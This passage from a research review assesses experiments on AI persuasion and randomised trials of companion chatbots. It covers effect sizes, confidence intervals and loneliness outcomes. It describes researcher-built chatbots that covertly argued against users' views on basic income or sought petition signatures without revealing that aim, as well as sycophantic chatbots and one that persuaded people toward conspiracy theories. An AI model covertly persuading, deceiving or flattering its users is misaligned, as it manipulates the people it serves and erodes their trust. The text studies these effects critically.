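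Newer models may also be better at persuasion. Nearly half of the participants in the meta-analysis came from one paper by Chen, Kalla, Le and others, which did use live conversations, with Claude Sonnet 3.7. A year later, Chen and colleagues noted that earlier research had found no advantage for AI over ordinary campaign methods, but reported an advantage for the latest models. The meta-analysis was therefore a fair summary of the evidence in early 2025 but is now out of date.

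The AI tied with people when it was slowed to human speed, so speed explains its lead. The lead is still real, because nobody slows AI down outside an experiment and no debater can type 300 words in a second. But the setting favoured the AI, because the human persuaders were talking to strangers and couldn't paste in prepared text or draft a reply while they waited. A friend or a doorstep canvasser has advantages that are lost in a typed conversation. The claim that AI is more persuasive than skilled people in typed conversations with strangers is provisional, because it rests on one team's experiments, and the broader claim that AI is more persuasive than people in general is unconfirmed.

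### What personal details add

A common fear is that an AI will know enough about each person to find the argument that works on them. The usual evidence is *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025). In the study's online debates, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had a few facts about the participant, such as age and political leaning. Without those facts, its advantage was not statistically significant.

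Testing whether the personal details made the difference requires comparing the AI that had them with the AI that didn't, because a significant result and a non-significant one can differ very little. According to Hölbling and colleagues, each of the study's two comparisons with humans involved 300 people. An experiment with 150 people in each group has 80% power only for effects of about 0.32 standard deviations or more, which is nearly the size of the whole effect of Velez's persuasive chat. A study of that size can't reliably detect a modest added effect from personalisation.

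Larger studies have found that personalisation has little effect. In the *Science* paper, its effect was small but distinguishable from zero, and Stafford notes in *Language models are persuasive* that other studies have found small effects or none. Velez and colleagues describe the effects of political microtargeting, which matches messages to people's characteristics, as modest. None of this work closely replicates Salvi's debates, so the claim that personal details add a lot to persuasion has been neither confirmed nor contradicted, and the claim that they add a little is provisional.

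The debunking chatbots responded to each person's stated reasons for a belief, which vary widely. About the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory, 60% of the supporting claims made by Rabb's participants came from only one person each, so a general leaflet would miss most of them. Answering people's actual reasons may therefore matter much more than knowing their age or party, but *Just the Facts* lists the effect of this kind of tailoring among the questions that still need an experiment.

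### Is it the facts?

Many researchers now think AI persuades by supplying a lot of information. This idea combines two claims, one with better evidence than the other.

One claim is that arguments with evidence persuade better than arguments without it. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, 1,290 conspiracy believers talked to an AI in one of eight versions of the debunking setup. The standard version reduced belief by 10.9 points, compared with 3.8 points for a version in which the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. The other changes, such as presenting the conversation as a debate or telling the AI to inform rather than persuade, made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so rapport from several exchanges can't be the main cause of the effect.

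In the version without evidence, the AI replaced facts with stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, for example by asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. Participants may have found that irritating, in which case the comparison exaggerates the value of facts. But evidence also made AI more persuasive in the political trials. According to Costello and colleagues, Lin's AI canvassers became much less persuasive in Canada and Poland when they couldn't use factual claims, and instructions to use plenty of facts and evidence worked best in the *Science* experiments. The finding that evidence makes AI more persuasive is provisional because these three papers share an author.

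The other claim is that AI is persuasive because of the number of facts it presents. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI had no significant advantage over people.

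That correlation is striking, but nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. A persuader who makes many claims may also write more clearly or stick to the subject. Slowing the AI down was randomised, and it cut the average number of claims from about 37 to 12, but it also made the messages shorter and the replies slower. Any of these changes could explain why the AI lost its lead.

*Just the Facts* conflicts less than it appears to with the idea that making more claims makes an AI more persuasive. When the researchers told the AI to be brief, it used half as many words and a third fewer claims, yet belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the standard version. But Hackenburg's analysis implies that each extra claim adds less than the one before, so that persuasiveness depends on the proportional change in claims. Slowing the AI down removed about two-thirds of its claims and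 reduced its effect by 4.2 points. On the same curve, the brief version's drop from 26 claims to 18 should reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, and *Just the Facts* could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more.

The claim that AI is persuasive because it states many facts is therefore unconfirmed. A good test would randomly assign the AI to make 5, 15 or 40 factual claims in messages of equal length, sent at the same speed.

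In Hackenburg's data, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were barely more likely to suspect their conversation partner of making things up when more of the claims were false. These findings are also correlational, but they are consistent with the experiment in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories. If they hold up, accuracy rules would have to apply to the companies that build and deploy these systems, because users can't be relied on to notice the errors.

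## Persuasion measured in actions and in everyday use

AI can be as influential in everyday life as it is in survey experiments only if people act on their new views and have persuasive conversations with AI that nobody arranged. Experiments published in 2026 tested both conditions. They found that AI got people to act fairly easily once a conversation had begun, but that persuasive conversations were rare in ordinary use.

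### Petitions and donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each experiment randomly assigned every participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, pig farming and child poverty. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

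To sign the petition, participants had to enter a name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it, and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

In the first experiment, participants could also donate part of a bonus of 50p to £4 to the petition's sponsor. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave 8p more on average. They also worked slightly harder at a dull task that earned the sponsor 3p per click, but this difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out the child poverty petition.

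Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger effect on donations in the last experiment of their comparison of AI with expert persuaders. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. In the experiment, 2,888 people had a typed conversation with a canvasser or an AI, or a neutral chat, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the canvasser conversations nor the AI conversations had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

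These are real actions, but they required little of participants, who signed or donated during a paid survey, minutes after a conversation about the cause. Some may have wanted to please the researchers. The petition experiments also had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether an AI collects more signatures than a human volunteer.

A conversation with AI seems to make people more likely to sign a petition or give a small sum straight afterwards. This finding is provisional because the five researchers on the petition paper also worked on the donation experiment. The claim that AI changes votes or other high-stakes decisions is unconfirmed.

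### Whether changing minds and prompting action go together

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the versions of the AI that changed the most minds also collected the most signatures, and found no significant correlation in either experiment. The first had 15 conditions, five AI models with three types of instruction each, and the correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. The second had eight conditions, one for each persuasion strategy, and the correlation was 0.18. They warn that research on attitudes "may generalize poorly to behaviour".

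The warning is sensible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. The relevant sample size is the number of conditions, not the thousands of people in them. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight conditions, a correlation of 0.18 has an interval from −0.60 to 0.79. Combining the two experiments gives a narrower interval, from −0.37 to 0.51, but a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

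Two other problems push such correlations towards zero. Chance affects each condition's estimate, and in the second experiment it would account for about a third of the variation in the strategies' effects on signing. Those effects also ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. In addition, a correlation between conditions can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. The claim that AI's effects on attitudes and actions are unrelated is therefore unconfirmed.

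The evidence about facts is better, because the researchers randomly assigned the AI's instructions. In the first experiment, telling the AI to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But both kinds of instruction raised signing by 12 or 13 points. In the second experiment, where this comparison was preregistered, information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

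Every strategy raised signing by at least 16.2 points, so facts did move people, but they had no advantage over approaches such as helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2 points) or letting the AI combine all the strategies (23.7 points). Facts about the action may work better than facts about the issue. The AI that beat the canvassers focused on what each donation would achieve, although that experiment didn't compare it with an AI using another strategy. The finding that information about an issue is no better than other approaches at getting people to act is provisional.

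One explanation is that attitude change and signing involve different people. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. Someone who already dislikes how farms treat pigs doesn't need to be persuaded, but may never have come across a petition.

Measures of attitudes can also exaggerate AI's effect on behaviour. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues described earlier, AI changed average belief about as much when it promoted conspiracy theories as when it debunked them. But debunking greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promotion had little effect on them. Nobody published these posts, so they are only a step closer to real behaviour. Still, a policymaker who looked only at beliefs would probably overestimate how far the conspiracy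 theories would spread.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

In most persuasion experiments, the persuasive conversation is guaranteed to take place. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't, in a preregistered trial that ended in October 2026. They built a chatbot service with features similar to ChatGPT's and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand.

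The researchers paid participants to use the chatbot for four weeks, on tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it. Average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

In the stealth group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income. It was told to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. For example, if a supporter asked about automation and jobs, the chatbot might mention basic income and add a reason for caution. The control group used the same chatbot without the instruction. The third group did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income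 as part of the final survey.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation shifted it about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers also treated one question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. Stealth persuasion would have changed that vote by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21.

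### How often the argument reached anyone

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. All three groups got these changes, and users could still talk about other things. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention of basic income. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

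An average over the whole group therefore includes many people who received no argument at all. To estimate the effect on those who did, Velez and colleagues used this calculation:

*effect on people reached* = *effect on everyone assigned* / *share reached because of the assignment*

The share was 51%, lower than the 60% who saw any mention, because it counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 (0.068 before rounding). This assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never received such an argument, a reasonable assumption here.

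An effect of 0.068 is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so low exposure is only part of the explanation. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open chat, and many participants had read them days or weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. However, the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the results, and people who had recently discussed money or work may differ from the rest.

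An earlier test on the same service suggests that hidden persuasion can work when people do discuss the subject. For about a week in July, the chatbot had secret instructions to tell half the participants that social media is good for mental health and to give the other half a balanced account. The researchers paid everyone to discuss social media with it.

| What the AI did | When researchers measured opinion | Effect (standard deviations) |
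|---|---|---|
| Hidden case for social media, in conversations that researchers paid for | During the test | 0.17 |
| | Three weeks later | 0.10 |
| | About nine weeks later | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Hidden arguments about basic income, whenever the subject fitted | After eight weeks, everyone assigned | 0.034 |
| | After eight weeks, people reached | 0.068 |
| One open conversation about basic income | Straight afterwards | 0.36 |

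The researchers didn't preregister the social media test, so its result is unconfirmed. If it holds up, the main limit on hidden persuasion is how often people bring up the subject, not their ability to recognize the persuasion.

### How far to trust the stealth result

The 95% confidence interval for the stealth effect runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The result counts as significant (*p* = 0.025) because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would double the *p*-value to about 0.05. Velez and colleagues registered the one-sided test in advance, so they didn't choose it to make a weak result significant, but the result is borderline either way. None of the seven weekly surveys during the trial detected an effect. It is therefore unclear whether the hidden arguments changed opinion at all.

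The top of the interval is more useful because it makes an average effect much larger than 0.07 unlikely, even though the researchers chose an issue on which people should be easy to persuade and added features to increase the effect.

The comparison with the open conversation is less secure than the headline ratio of ten to one suggests. Participants answered the questions straight after the open chat, and its purpose was obvious to them, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 effect lasted. In the comparison with expert persuaders, about 15% of AI's immediate effect remained after five to ten months. If the open conversation's effect faded as much, only about 0.05 would remain, which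 is close to the stealth effect. This is only an illustration, because the issues and delays differ.

The trial also tested only one issue, basic income, and a deliberately restrained instruction. A company that wanted to influence its users could train the model to be more persuasive, favour certain sources or slant answers on many subjects at once. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, so a campaign about abortion or a presidential candidate would probably have less effect. The finding that a discreet hidden instruction has little effect on opinion about one policy is therefore provisional, and the much broader claim that companies cannot covertly persuade their users remains unconfirmed.

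### What users noticed

Even this restrained instruction made the chatbot slightly less popular. People in the stealth group were more likely than those in the control group to say that it seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations.

Velez and colleagues suggest that this loss of goodwill would discourage companies from manipulating their users. This is plausible, since a company that argued more forcefully would be easier to catch. In May 2025, users soon noticed when xAI's Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball.

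But the trial's evidence for this loss of goodwill is thin. The researchers added these questions to their plan late and treated the analysis as exploratory, and the differences were only just significant after adjusting for the number of questions. People in the stealth group did not trust the chatbot measurably less or send it measurably fewer messages. The researchers were also paying them to use it, so the trial couldn't show whether dissatisfied users would leave.

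Survey experiments rarely measure such reactions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion forces exposure on participants and does not examine whether people regard the approach as legitimate.

### An old problem in persuasion research

Researchers noticed the gap between experiments and everyday life long before chatbots. In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why messages changed many people's attitudes in experiments but few people's in surveys of ordinary audiences. One reason he gave was that an experiment exposes everyone to the message, while in ordinary life people choose what to read and hear, and tend to choose things they already agree with.

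Field experiments on election campaigns give the clearest modern evidence. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 experiments on methods such as mail, phone calls and canvassing with nine new ones run with a door-to-door canvassing organisation. The best estimate of the effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Contact many months beforehand often changed preferences at first, but the effect faded before election day.

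Campaigns could sometimes win votes, though, by finding persuadable people and telling them about a candidate's unusually unpopular positions. Contact also had an effect in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Basic income has had supporters in both parties, so it resembles a ballot measure more than a contest between a Democrat and a Republican. Kalla, who also worked on the stealth trial, and Broockman studied human campaigns and conventional advertising, so their results don't show what AI would do, but they are a reason to doubt that a shift in candidate support measured straight after a chat would last until election day.

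### Is the risk overstated?

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. AI has improved the second step much more than the first. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting someone's attention is the hard part, and reports Chen and colleagues' cost estimates. When the cost of reaching people is included, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, which is a useful saving but not a revolutionary one.

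When campaigns use AI to text voters, few voters get into a long conversation. A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), about 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. So out of 1,000 voters, about 5 to 20 have anything like the conversations that researchers study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites another campaign in which 1.7% replied.

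Tadepalli also argues that the 2026 midterm elections showed no sign of AI persuasion. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence because advertisements differ from conversations, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and such a comparison could not detect an effect of half a point.

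Others worry more about small effects on very large numbers of people. If a hidden instruction changed the votes of 1% of 10 million users, those 100,000 votes could decide a close election. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter. But their estimate of 1 percentage point has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, which for 10 million users is a range from −160,000 to 370,000 votes.

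Small effects might also build up over years of use. In the stealth trial, people whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the topic heard over twice as many hidden arguments as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. However, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a build-up as large as the trial's average effect. Better evidence will be hard to get, because Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, concluded from experiments with partisan media that detecting an accumulating effect would take an unrealistic number of participants.

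How much exposure limits persuasion depends on who is persuading. A campaign has to find voters and get them to reply, so the view that survey experiments overstate the risk has better support for campaigns. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention and only needs the right subject to come up, though elections rarely do. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Hidden persuasion would have far more opportunities on subjects people ask about every day, such as work and money, and those subjects deserve as much testing as elections.

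## Randomised trials of companion chatbots lasting weeks

Attachment to a chatbot takes longer to form than a changed opinion, which a survey experiment can measure within minutes, so researchers studying attachment have to follow people for days or weeks. Several teams have now done this with random assignment. Their results differ partly because they measured different outcomes and compared chatbots with different alternatives.

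### What counts as attachment

In psychology, attachment is a bond with someone a person relies on for safety and comfort. The theory began with infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to partners, pets and even objects. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four signs of attachment. A toddler in a playground shows all four: she stays near her father (proximity maintenance), cries if he leaves (separation distress), runs to him when she falls (safe haven), and explores more boldly because he is there (secure base). De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots also show all four, but calls the evidence for a secure base tentative.

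None of the trials described here measured all four. Participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, how close they felt to the chatbot, or whether they wanted AI companionship in future. These answers are relevant to attachment but don't establish it, since people can also be sad when a television series ends.

### Wanting and liking

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial. It tested relationship-seeking AI, meaning a model adjusted to show personality and emotion and to build a bond with the user. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found the direction in those numbers that separates warm, sociable replies from cold, formal ones, and added or subtracted it while the model was writing. They used five settings, from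 −1 (coldest) through 0 (the model's normal behaviour) to +1 (warmest). At the warm end, the model joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to a model at one setting for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned the topic (personal and emotional matters or government policy) and whether the model could see earlier conversations. In a separate study, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

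On 100-point scales, people with a warm model reported 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended than people with a cold one. They also felt 10.3 points more understood, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future was 5.8 points higher. People found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold models after the first conversation, but 4 points more after the twentieth. The gap narrowed partly because the warm models' appeal faded, but about half of the change came from people growing to like the cold models more.

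Kirk and colleagues interpret this pattern using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the urge to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues treat engagement ratings as a measure of liking and sadness at parting as a measure of wanting. Sadness rose over the month, slightly faster with warmer models, while engagement ratings for those models fell.

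The evidence that wanting and liking diverged is weaker than the evidence for the 6-point difference. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when the end of a conversation also meant losing daily access to the model, so the sadness question was no longer measuring quite the same thing. Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. In the same analysis, wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The 23% is therefore not a sign of a distinct group becoming dependent.

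Warm models produced this pattern in about one more user in every 23 than cold models did. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.025) but would be borderline in a two-sided one.

The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end of the study, and 44% did. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest model. Goodbyes were about twice as common after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

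Provisional evidence suggests that a warm model makes people sadder at parting and more interested in future AI companionship than a cold one does, but it is unconfirmed that such models cause dependence.

### More warmth is not always more effective

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the +0.5 setting and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that excessive displays of emotion put people off, much as a robot that looks almost human can. The trial tested only five settings, which locate the peak only roughly, and one fairly old model, Llama-3.1-70B, so the shape of the curve is provisional.

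If the curve is right, a rule against only the most extreme emotional displays would miss the versions with the greatest effect. Kirk and colleagues had another AI score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model scored about +0.28. Making such a model neutral would probably change sadness at parting by less than 6 points, because the 6-point difference is between warm models and ones the researchers had deliberately made cold.

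Some of the biggest differences were in how people saw the AI. Participants who used a warm model placed it 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. They were 11.0 points more likely to say that AI seems conscious and 4.9 points more likely to say that it really is conscious or has feelings, although most participants still thought it was not. In the study with a single conversation, the effect on belief in real consciousness was only 0.9 points and not significant.

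It is provisional that weeks with a relationship-seeking model make people somewhat more inclined to believe AI is conscious.

### Memory and personal details

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered trial at Google DeepMind, tested whether a chatbot creates a stronger bond when it has personal information about the user. Participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days getting relationship advice from a chatbot. One version received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third received no information about the user. The analysis covered the 992 people who completed all five sessions and passed at least one attention check.

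Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. Average closeness was 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the questionnaire profile and 4.16 with the ordinary chatbot, which had neither. The 95% confidence intervals for both comparisons with the ordinary chatbot exclude differences much larger than 0.3 points.

Closeness rose from day to day in all three groups, which Akbulut and colleagues attribute to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not separate the effect of exposure from the effect of answering the same questions five times. More worryingly, after the study participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Without a group that spent the week doing something else, it is also hard to know how much of this the conversations caused.

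Personalisation did change some other outcomes. After the first session, people with either personalised version were less willing to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations on the paper's calculation. The version with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on, so the likely cause is its instructions for personalising replies. In an exploratory analysis, the rate at which people revealed personal details also rose faster with the memory version, although they did not report being more open.

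In Kirk and colleagues' trial, access to earlier conversations had no effect on how engaging or likeable users found the model, or on their wellbeing. It made the model seem 3.0 points more like a friend, about a fifth as much as warmth did. The finding that memory adds little to closeness is provisional, because the two trials measured different outcomes and neither lasted longer than a month. Someone who has confided in the same chatbot for two years may value its memory much more.

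### Loneliness after two or three weeks

Two smaller trials tested whether regular conversations with a chatbot change people's social lives. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a scale that includes sense of belonging) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

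With about 78 people in each group, the trial had 80% power only for effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. If the true effect were 0.2, the trial would have had about a 24% chance of detecting it. The result makes a large effect of Replika on the average user's social life over three weeks unlikely, but does not rule out a modest benefit or harm.

The one difference between the groups was that, after one and two weeks, Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. This difference did not appear after three weeks.

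The other trial is *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, by Li, Folk and colleagues. They assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. According to the University of British Columbia's news release, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing.

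Gizmodo's *Lonely people are better off texting strangers than messaging a chatbot* reports that students in both texting groups exchanged about eight to ten messages on average. That is little contact compared with how much devoted users talk to companion apps.

De Freitas points out that the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. He also suggests that a fellow student could offer a route into a wider social circle. That would be an advantage of human company rather than a flaw in the experiment, but the first two points are fair, and they mean that the trial compared one particular kind of human contact with one particular chatbot setup. De Freitas also has an interest in the dispute, because he led the research that Li's result seems to challenge. Li's trial found that texting a fellow student eased new students'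 loneliness more than a supportive chatbot did, but this finding is provisional. Li's team says the result may not apply to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

### Relief straight after a chat

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) includes four preregistered experiments. In one, talking to a chatbot for 15 minutes reduced loneliness by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale. Talking to a person reduced it by 7.1 points, and sitting alone increased it by 4.9. The researchers concluded that the chatbot was about as good as a human stranger, but those two groups had only 54 and 46 people, too few to show that the effects were equal. They also excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly because of a confusing question, though the results held when they didn't exclude people based on that question.

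Another experiment compared three chatbots built on the same model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after conversations with a caring companion and by 2.1 points after conversations with a formal assistant, but did not change significantly after conversations with a bot that could only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. In a follow-up that asked about loneliness only after the conversation, it was 11.3 points lower with the companion than with the limited bot.

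The experiment most relevant to longer use lasted a week. The analysis covered 314 people who chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes a day and 362 who only answered a short daily survey. Loneliness in the chatbot group averaged 36.6 before each conversation and 30.7 afterwards. The survey group's average works out at about 36, almost the same as the chatbot group's before each chat. The relief therefore seems to have worn off by the next day. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in both groups, possibly because daily questions about their feelings made participants feel that someone cared.

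The brief experiments and the longer trials are therefore compatible, because a chat can relieve loneliness for a while without leaving someone less lonely two weeks later. De Freitas describes the relief as "acute rather than durable". Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern for mood. It was 2.5 points better after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month. The finding that chats immediately relieve loneliness is provisional, because all the experiments that support it come from one team.

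### How the comparison group changes the answer

The trials ask different questions because their control groups did different things.

| Trial | Compared with | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | A short daily survey | 1 week | Less lonely straight after chatting |
| Li and colleagues | A one-sentence daily journal | 2 weeks | No advantage for loneliness, less negative mood |
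| Li and colleagues | Texting another student | 2 weeks | Smaller benefit from the chatbot |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Kirk and colleagues | A colder version of the same model | 4 weeks | No difference in emotional or social health |

A treatment is most likely to look effective when the control group does nothing. De Freitas describes a six-week trial in which students given a wellness chatbot became less lonely and felt better than students given no app. The chatbot itself may have caused some of that benefit, but so may having a daily routine, expecting to feel better, or knowing that researchers were taking an interest. Having the control group play word games or keep a journal helps rule out much of this. The benefit has not appeared in comparisons with another activity, so the claim that companion chatbots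 lastingly reduce loneliness is unconfirmed.

A harmless chatbot can look harmful if a trial compares it only with something very helpful. If Li's trial had compared the chatbot only with texting a student, a newspaper could have reported that chatbot users ended up lonelier than other students. That would have been misleading, because the chatbot users did no worse than the journal group, who wrote a sentence a day.

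In Kirk's trial, people who spent the month discussing emotional matters ended in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people in the other study who had only one conversation, those who discussed policy were better off and those who discussed emotions were no worse off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm. Their explanation is tentative because the single-conversation group was not part of the same random assignment.

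The comparison between warm and cold models is more secure and very precise, with confidence intervals of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and −0.02 to 0.10 for social health. The provisional conclusion is that making a general-purpose chatbot warmer has almost no effect on the average adult's wellbeing over a month. This comparison can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because every participant used one.

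The clearest sign of social harm comes from a trial of sycophantic AI, which affirms whatever the user thinks. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent no less time with other people than the neutral group did.

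This result is provisional and needs replication more than most, because satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Three of the trial's four main outcomes, including how well people felt understood by other humans, did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots. On the fourth, users of the sycophantic chatbot were significantly closer to preferring it over friends and family for advice. The researchers had also chosen topics, such as ending a friendship, on which uncritical agreement was likely to matter. The published comparison is with a neutral chatbot, so it doesn't show whether people who used the sycophantic one became less satisfied than they would have been with no AI.

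### Heavier users were not chosen at random

The most widely discussed evidence of harm comes from a joint study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments significantly affected the outcomes, which included loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

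The second result is weaker evidence than the first, although both come from a randomised trial, because participants decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot beyond the required minimum. Suppose one participant has just moved to a new city and knows nobody, while another has a busy family. The newcomer will probably be lonelier and have more free evenings to chat, so heavy use and loneliness would go together even if the chatbot had no effect on either person. The chatbot might also make lonely people lonelier, which would produce the same correlation.

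*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports the opposite correlation in its week-long experiment, where people who sent more messages had slightly larger falls in loneliness after chatting. That doesn't prove a benefit either, since people who were enjoying the conversation probably kept typing.

The claim that heavier use causes loneliness or dependence is unconfirmed. To test this, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for instance by asking some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for an hour. They could also randomly encourage some people to cut down, then divide the effect of that encouragement on the whole group by the change in use it produced, as Velez and colleagues did with exposure to hidden arguments.

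### Does seeing the chatbot as human cause the effects?

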